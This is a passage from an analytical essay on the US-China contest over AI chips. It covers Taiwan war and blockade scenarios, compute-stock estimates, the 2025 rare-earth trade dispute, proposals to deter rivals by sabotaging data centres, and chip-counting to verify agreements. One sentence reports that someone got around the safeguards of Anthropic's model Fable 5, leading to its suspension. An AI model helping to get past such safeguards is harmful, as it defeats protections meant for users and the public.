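| Rising tension without a major crisis | −0.6% | −0.2% | −0.2% |

In the war and blockade scenarios, the economists assumed that output in industries that use chips falls as fast as the supply of chips. They then traced the effects on other industries through input–output tables and added losses from trade and financial markets. In the blockade, China's loss as a share of GDP is 2.8 times that of the United States. This is close to Epoch AI's ratio, but the two figures measure different things and are based on similar kinds of data.

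In a war, China would lose only 1.7 times as large a share. Bloomberg Economics assumed that China would keep its own chips, mostly older types, for its factories instead of exporting them. Chinese manufacturers would then lack 30% of their chips, while production outside China would fall by 75% in advanced electronics and by 65% in other industries that use chips. China would still suffer more overall because it would lose its trade with the United States and much of its trade with American allies.

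The American figure may be too low. Bloomberg Economics warns that a war could crash stock markets and cut investment by more than it modelled, because both depend heavily on optimism about AI. Eyck Freymann of the Hoover Institution told Fox News that losing access to advanced chips could set off a financial crisis like the one that followed Lehman Brothers' collapse. In January 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a disruption of Taiwanese chip production the "single biggest threat to the world economy" (Thornhill, 2026).

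### What a cut-off would do to AI

A rough calculation can compare how much computing power each country would have left, which GDP estimates do not show. It starts from the earlier figures of 14.4 million H100e in the United States and 1.8 million inside China, leaving out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad because they would probably lose them in a war. If nothing interrupts supply, the United States is assumed to get 18 million H100e a year, which is 78% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. The calculation also assumes that China makes 1 million a year for itself in every case and that neither rate grows.

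| Situation | United States (million H100e) | China (million H100e) | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 14.4 | 1.8 | 8 times |
| After three years without interruption | 68 | 4.8 | 14 times |
| After three years with a tenth of the American supply | 20 | 4.8 | 4 times |
| After three years with no new American supply | 14.4 | 4.8 | 3 times |

A cut-off would therefore prevent most of the expected growth in the United States' stock of AI chips, but the country would keep the chips it already has. If China produced a constant 1 million H100e a year, it would need more than 12 years to match the American stock, even if that stock stopped growing. China could catch up much sooner if its production grew quickly, but a war would make it harder to import the machines and materials it needs to expand.

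China would gain little time. In the earlier example, an eightfold US advantage in computing power means that China lags by about ten months. Three years into a complete cut-off, the advantage would be only threefold, but China's computing power would be growing by about a fifth a year instead of quadrupling. If algorithms still improved threefold a year, China's effective compute would grow 3.6 times a year and the lag would still be about ten months. But that lag would mean a smaller difference in ability, because AI would be improving more slowly in both countries.

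*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* reaches a similar view without a calculation. The post predicts that a conflict would slow AI progress everywhere, but suggests that the United States might keep much of its advantage, because it would still have TSMC's Arizona factory and Intel, while China would lose its supply of foreign chips. The outcome depends largely on how fast each country could expand domestic production. The post cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a much more pessimistic one that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

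### Is China's opportunity passing?

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that an attack on Taiwan would slow American AI less once TSMC can make and package enough chips elsewhere. If Beijing wanted to use such an attack to catch up, it would have to act before then. The chips already in the United States give the argument some further support, since each year of normal deliveries gives American labs more computing power that an attack could not destroy.

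But China's dependence is falling as well. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns that if China becomes independent of Taiwanese factories much faster than the United States does, the United States will be the more vulnerable of the two. Beijing would then have a reason to wait, and it already has military ones. Bloomberg Economics expects China to have the larger submarine fleet by 2030–2035, while its armed forces still lack combat experience and are struggling with corruption.

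Relocation also affects the older idea of the silicon shield, that other countries will protect Taiwan because they need its chips. Domino Theory argues that if the United States can make enough chips at home, it may tolerate losing Taiwan's factories, and Beijing may be more willing to test whether Americans would fight. Factories in Arizona could make Taiwan a less useful target in the AI competition but also give Washington less reason to defend it. Most Taiwanese people think that moving production abroad weakens the shield.

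Taiwanese officials have begun to play down the "silicon shield". In February 2026, President Lai Ching-te said the United States had supported Taiwan since before the island's chip industry became important. Deputy Foreign Minister Chen Ming-chi said he was "not a true believer in the silicon shield" and pointed to Taiwan's geography, values and democracy.

### Seizing the factories or stopping them

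Many arguments that China won't go to war over chips show only that it could not use TSMC's factories after capturing them. Amir Najafi of the Institute for Economics and Peace expects sanctions and the departure of skilled staff to make them very hard to run. Domino Theory states that "a seized TSMC is a destroyed TSMC". These are strong objections to the idea that China would invade to get chips, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe a China that wants to deny chips to the United States, and ruining the factories would do that.

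The Council on Foreign Relations points out that China would hardly be cutting its companies' ties to TSMC if it wanted to take over the factories. The policy does not rule out the denial motive, since it would also make sense for a government preparing to do without the factories. But it is equally consistent with a government that fears American sanctions and has no plan to attack.

Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, examined whether Taiwan could deter an invasion by threatening to destroy its own chip factories, and found that the threat would have limited credibility. If China's aim were to cut off America's chip supply, the threat would not deter it at all.

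### Blockade

China could interrupt the supply of chips without invading. It could announce that a new customs authority must inspect everything entering or leaving Taiwan, and station Chinese coast guard ships around the island, with the navy further out. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a full blockade would exhaust chip inventories elsewhere within weeks. Taiwan imports its energy, so its factories might have to stop. If they did, they could need months to resume exports after the blockade ended.

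In a partial blockade, inspectors could in principle hold AI chips bound for American data centres and let through the ordinary chips that Chinese factories need. China would lose less than in a total blockade, but Taiwan could respond by refusing to supply China, and the United States might try to break the blockade by force. Bloomberg Economics considers a total blockade unlikely because it would not guarantee control of Taiwan and could easily lead to war. It considers rising tension without a major crisis the most likely of its five scenarios.

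China might also use pressure on Taiwan to obtain chips. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that Washington might loosen its export controls to end a blockade, or even give China access to technology from TSMC or ASML. Such a settlement could do more for Chinese AI than destroying the factories would, and American leaders would be more likely to accept it if they didn't think AI was decisive.

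Conflict disrupted oil shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, giving some warning of the economic damage a Taiwan crisis could cause. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) urges European governments to work with Taipei against pressure short of war, such as economic coercion and damage to submarine cables.

### What Beijing has said and done

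Chinese leaders wanted Taiwan long before AI chips existed, and every leader since Mao Zedong has made unification a central goal. When Xi Jinping met President Trump in Beijing in May 2026, he called Taiwan "the most important issue in China-U.S. relations" and warned of conflict if the two countries mishandled it. His warning concerned Taiwan's political status, not its chip factories.

Xi has ordered China's armed forces to be ready by 2027 to invade Taiwan, according to Powers-Riggs and Bresnick. China's forces have held seven major exercises around the island since 2022, and in one of the latest they fired live rockets into waters close to its coast. These actions show that China is preparing the option of using force, but not why it would do so, because it would need the same forces whatever its motive.

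The public evidence connecting chips with a possible attack is thin. In May 2022, Chen Wenling, an economist at a think tank under China's main planning agency, made a personal proposal that China seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions. In October 2025, the day after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the Chinese embassy in Washington posted that a Chinese satellite system was watching Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has its headquarters and eight factories. Domino Theory interprets the post as a hint of what could happen if export controls continued. The embassy addressed the message to "separatist forces", so the connection with export controls is an inference.

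Neither Powers-Riggs and Bresnick nor Domino Theory quotes a Chinese leader citing slowing American AI as a reason to attack. Leaders would have good reason to keep such a plan secret, so the absence of such a quote is weak evidence against it. But the argument rests mainly on outsiders' views of Beijing's interests.

A war could also start for other reasons and still transform the AI competition. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers this a serious possibility. It cites a prediction market that gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, though it considers the first figure a little high. Preparations that made sense mainly for a cut-off in chip supplies would be better evidence of a chip motive, such as Chinese factories building up unusually large stocks of ordinary Taiwanese chips.

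## How a contest over hardware differs from a contest over ideas

China could blockade Taiwan's chip factories because they are large buildings in known places, whereas ideas have no fixed location. If chips were plentiful and good AI methods were scarce, the United States and China would compete mainly over people, papers and access to models.

### A rivalry over ideas

In a contest over ideas, labs would publish nothing useful about training and would divide the work so that few employees knew a whole method. Governments would control who could join a lab, travel abroad or work for a foreign company. They would also keep foreigners from using the best models, because a lab can learn from a rival model's answers.

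Some elements of a contest over ideas already exist alongside the chip controls. The leading American labs keep their methods secret and try to prevent distillation. China's October 2025 rules on rare earths, since paused, barred Chinese citizens from helping foreign mines and magnet makers without a licence, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. A government could write a similar rule for AI researchers. Export controls have also been applied to an AI model. Days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 in 2026, someone found a way around its safeguards, and the controls required Anthropic to suspend it for all users. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes a backlash from companies and middle powers, which worried about relying on a model that Washington could switch off.

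Armies would have less to attack in a rivalry over ideas than in one over hardware, and a lead might be too short to be worth a war. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI abilities spread so fast that an advantage lasts only months. He uses this to argue against weakening safety rules to move faster, but a short-lived advantage also gives a government less reason to attack a rival that is ahead. The argument would fail if automated research let the leader turn a lead of a few months into a large difference in ability.

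Rivals would also know less about each other in a contest over ideas. A large data centre is visible from space long before it opens, while a new training method may exist only in a few files. Jason Ross Arnold points out in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials, although they had been watching Chinese AI for years. Governments that cannot see what a rival has found may assume the worst.

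### The rare-earth exchange of 2025

Disputes over hardware spread easily because making a chip takes materials and machines from many countries, and each side controls some of them. China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in strong magnets and some chip-coating materials. It began requiring export licences for certain rare earths and magnets on 4 April 2025, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

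The United States then issued the Affiliates Rule on 29 September. Until then, a Chinese company on an American blacklist could often buy controlled goods through an unlisted subsidiary. The new rule extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains.

Ten days later, China replied with *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), which required a Chinese permit for certain goods made and sold entirely outside China if listed Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of their value. A Japanese company selling a $1,000 motor to a German one could have needed a permit because the magnet contained one dollar's worth of dysprosium. The ministry would in principle refuse permits to foreign military users, blacklisted companies, and subsidiaries at least half owned by a blacklisted company.

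Beijing would decide case by case on exports for making processors at 14 nanometres or below, for making advanced memory, and for AI research with potential military uses. All the leading AI processors fall within the 14-nanometre limit. Geopolitechs notes that the thresholds are almost identical to those in American chip controls. Beijing had also copied the way American rules reach goods made in other countries. Its half-ownership test looks like a response to the Affiliates Rule, but the notice was too long to draft easily in the ten days after that rule, so officials had probably prepared much of it earlier.

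Other notices issued the same day covered lithium batteries and graphite from 8 November, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The US government threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

Presidents Trump and Xi temporarily settled the dispute when they met in South Korea on 30 October. China agreed to suspend the October controls, issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, and end its investigations of American chip companies, according to Fortune (2025). The United States dropped the tariff threat, according to TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025). The United States also suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November, along with measures against Chinese shipbuilding, according to EY (2025). China's permit requirement for foreign-made goods, due to start on 1 December, therefore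 never took effect.

Both governments have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) gives that date for the Chinese controls, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives it for the American rule. The new American restrictions on rented chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that they did not resolve their disagreements over AI chips and export controls.

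Beijing did not initially respond to the new rule by restricting mineral exports. Five days after the rule, it extended the suspension of a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until 27 January, according to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Rhodium Group had expected tighter American limits on rented chips to provoke retaliation, and Beijing can still retaliate when the suspensions run out.

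The exchange escalated from a rule about subsidiaries to a threat against the world's chip factories in under two weeks. Three weeks after that, the two presidents had agreed to pause it, and the main American chip controls remained in place. Governments can suspend a licence requirement on a fixed date, and exporters soon notice if either government breaks its promise, but a lab cannot give back a training method it has learned from a rival.

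### Threats against data centres

The chips that train a frontier model are concentrated in a few large buildings, where a rival could damage them. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on this vulnerability. They think a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let that rival become the sole owner of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. Because each side expects sabotage, in their view, neither tries to race ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

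A state would begin by spying on the rival's labs and warning them off. It could then covertly disrupt training runs, attack a data centre's computers over the network and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest setting the red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design the next generation without people. They argue that frontier data centres are too large and too hot to put underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. To keep the threats from starting an accidental war, they want states to discuss their red lines, agree on steps of escalation and let each other verify what their data centres are doing.

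Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that the threat is credible. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. The earlier estimates of computing power partly support him. The largest American AI data centre, Colossus 2, has about 8% of US compute, and Huawei's site at Horinger has less than 5% of China's. Destroying either site would leave the country with most of its chips, but it could still delay a project that needed that site, which may be all the attacker wants.

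An attack could also start the war it was meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney also see no clear point at which to strike, because AI improves gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter, as American threats of retaliation for attacks on the power grid seem to do. But a government that strikes first also needs to know when to act. OpenAI's agents already do part of its research, and outsiders could not easily tell in which month they took over the rest.

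Arnold's objection follows from the difference between chips and ideas. A spy who sees China stockpiling chips for a new cloud service might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and might miss a new model design that needed no extra chips. The more AI progress comes from methods, the less a government can learn by watching data centres, and the less it gains by destroying one.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers anyway, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce them. This is a good argument for the warnings and inspections, which states could adopt without threatening anyone. The disagreement is over whether states would adopt them without threats. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will accept inspectors only under pressure, while Mazarr thinks threats would lead each side to watch the other with near paranoia.

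Deterrence of this kind also requires both countries to leave their AI projects open to attack. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), it is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and is able to sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if labs became very hard to hack, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Mazarr instead recommends spreading out and protecting AI infrastructure so that nobody gains by striking first, and formally promising not to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also aims to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. A country can't follow both kinds of advice, because protecting its data centres weakens the rival's threat to them.

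### Counting chips to verify an agreement

The United States and China have made some agreements about AI without any inspections. In September 2026 they agreed to open a channel for talks on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Counting chips could help to enforce a limit on the size of training runs, but it could not show whether either military keeps people involved in these decisions.

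*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how two hostile governments might check such a limit. They would first have to find the chips. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. They could also estimate the rough location of newer chips by timing their replies to signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip, because another machine with that key could reply in its place.

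The inspectors would next have to find out what the chips were doing. In compute accounting, the operator keeps a register of every job, and inspectors rerun a sample to check it. They need to account for enough chip-hours that a forbidden run would not fit into the rest. At 25% of peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 110 million H100-hours. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so inspectors would need to account for about seven-eighths of them to rule out such a run.

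The same method must be far more precise when applied to a whole country. China's 1.8 million H100e provide almost 16 billion chip-hours a year, and a secret run spread over many sites would use only 0.7% of them. In the United States, it would use less than 0.1% of the country's chip-hours. Such a run would be slow and awkward, but Scher and Thiergart expect cheating to take this form because inspectors would be watching the largest sites.

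Making most chips unsuitable for large training runs would therefore help. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users, since a token of text takes only a few bytes. Training would suffer badly, because groups that jointly train a model with 70 billion parameters normally have to exchange an adjustment for every parameter after each batch, or about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Training methods that need less communication would weaken this safeguard.

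Most of these techniques still needed years of work when Scher and Thiergart wrote. Rerunning jobs, for example, requires a data centre that both governments trust with their companies' secrets. Physical inspections could begin sooner and replace some of the missing technology. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers would also help, but all of this depends on governments letting inspectors in.

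Scher and Thiergart think export controls make verification easier by keeping AI chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to take part. But the controls also encourage China to build its own supply chain, which makes verification harder. Inspectors can follow chips from TSMC with the help of Taiwan and a few other governments, but they can enter SMIC's factories only if Beijing lets them.

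### How better algorithms weaken a compute limit

Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the main difficulties. If training becomes *a* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years a limit of *C* FLOP will allow training that once took *C* × *a*ᵗ FLOP. To keep the permitted models equally capable, governments would have to lower the limit to *C* / *a*ᵗ. The table applies this to an initial limit of 10²⁶ FLOP after two years, using the threefold rate from the earlier worked example and the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated.

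| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would once have taken | Limit that keeps ability constant | Time to reach that limit with 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 15 months |
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 weeks |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 weeks |

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, labs that obey the original limit could after two years train models that would once have needed almost twice as much compute as Grok 4. Lowering the limit would prevent this, but a site with 10,000 chips could then exceed it in weeks instead of more than a year, and inspectors would have to watch many more sites.

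The limit itself would probably slow algorithmic progress somewhat, though Barnett's study of compute caps suggests that much research would continue.

A fixed limit on compute could still keep the two countries level if both obey it and methods spread quickly. But a lab that kept a breakthrough secret could get far ahead without exceeding the limit. An agreement about chips therefore works better between countries that share their methods or fail to keep them secret.

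### Chip access as a bargaining counter

Some people see chips as something Washington can trade. Chinese companies badly want them, and the US government can release them in small amounts, attach conditions and cut off the supply again. It can also charge for access, as it did with the H200.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives three reasons why chips are not a permanent chokepoint. Smugglers get around the controls, developers can improve models through better algorithms and design, and countries also compete to put AI to use, which often requires only small models. Chatham House adds that Washington's frequent policy changes make it hard for allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan.

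The point about small models is stronger than the other two, because smuggling has not ended China's shortage and better algorithms help American labs too. Chips can also be worth bargaining over as long as the other side wants them now, even if they are not a permanent chokepoint.

Beijing's behaviour is better evidence for Chatham House's conclusion. China kept out most of the H200s that Washington had licensed, so the offer won few concessions from the Chinese government. In the 2025 truce, Washington traded the Affiliates Rule and the tariff threat for relief from China's rare-earth controls. Beijing still objects to the chip controls, so it may value other kinds of access more, such as access to chipmaking machines.

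Chatham House would also limit training compute, restrict who can use the best models and how much, and require checks on cloud customers. The November 2026 rule partly covers the customer checks. It may also have given Washington a better bargaining tool than the H200. A government cannot take back a chip it has sold, but it can let a licence for rented chips expire, and the data centre stays outside China. But each withdrawal gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei.

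The rare-earth truce runs out five weeks before the deadline for licensing existing chip rentals, so the two governments could bargain over both at once.
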